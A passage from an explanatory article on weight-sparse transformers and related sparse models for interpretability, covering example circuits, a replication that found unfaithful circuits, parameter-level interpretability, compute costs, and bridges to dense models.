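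The circuit for closing strings has 12 components and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron responds to either kind of opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts.

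Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one or two brackets. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far and applies a threshold. Two opening brackets in 40 tokens give the same average as one in 20, so the researchers predicted that a long nested list would fool the model. It did, and such lists also fooled dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a mistake that nobody had observed before is stronger evidence for this explanation than the circuit's small size.

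*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication on other tasks, mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits but found a flaw in the search algorithm. One test used a nonsense task in which the model should write "is" after male names and "when" after female names. The algorithm found a circuit of about 30 components that did this with over 95% accuracy, although the model had never learned such a rule. A sensible version of the task took about 10 components. On another task, many of the circuits gave the wrong answer when two people in a sentence had the same gender, while the full model was right 81% of the time. A small circuit that performs a task may therefore differ from the one the model uses. The replication used a harsher method of switching off components than Gao and colleagues did, which may have made the problem worse. The criticism concerns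 the search, not the sparse training itself.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined individual weights instead of circuits. They set a weight to zero, recorded which predictions changed, and had a language model write a short program that predicts where the weight matters. A weight counted as interpretable if the program also worked on new text. This was true for 15% of the nonzero MLP weights they sampled from a model by Gao and colleagues and 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Weights were much more often interpretable in the sparse models, but most still had no short description that passed the test.

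Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar capability, in training and in use. This is partly because graphics processors have special units for multiplying dense blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights can't use these units efficiently. On one common chip, they supply about 16 times as much computing power as all the other units combined. Gao and colleagues conclude that weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones.

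They therefore tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two together with "bridges", small learned maps that translate between the models' activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. The results are preliminary, and because each bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder, the method still has the approximation error.

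### Cost and scale

| Model | What is sparse | Largest size | Cost compared with a dense model of similar loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Transformer | Active MLP neurons | About 22 million weights, without embeddings | About 6 times as many weights |
| ParityTransformer | Input to each MLP | 1.3 billion parameters | 8 to 14 times the training cost |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Weights | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |

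All three are tiny by current standards. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, about 135 times as many as the largest ParityTransformer. The companies behind the strongest models of 2026 do not publish their sizes. On HellaSwag, a four-choice test of everyday knowledge where guessing gives 25%, the largest ParityTransformer scored 38.5%, while GPT-4 scored about 95% in 2023.

Mack and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders have been applied to much larger models, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with a dictionary of up to 34 million features. The autoencoders need only the activations of a finished network, so the network does not have to be retrained.

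Part of the gap for the ParityTransformer is due to its small budget, since its largest training run cost about $640. Nobody has tested whether the 8-fold overhead would hold in a model a hundred times larger. Gao and colleagues suggest training weight-sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 to look for patterns that also occur in larger networks. They also propose bridged models that cover only a narrow but important behaviour of a frontier model, such as deception.
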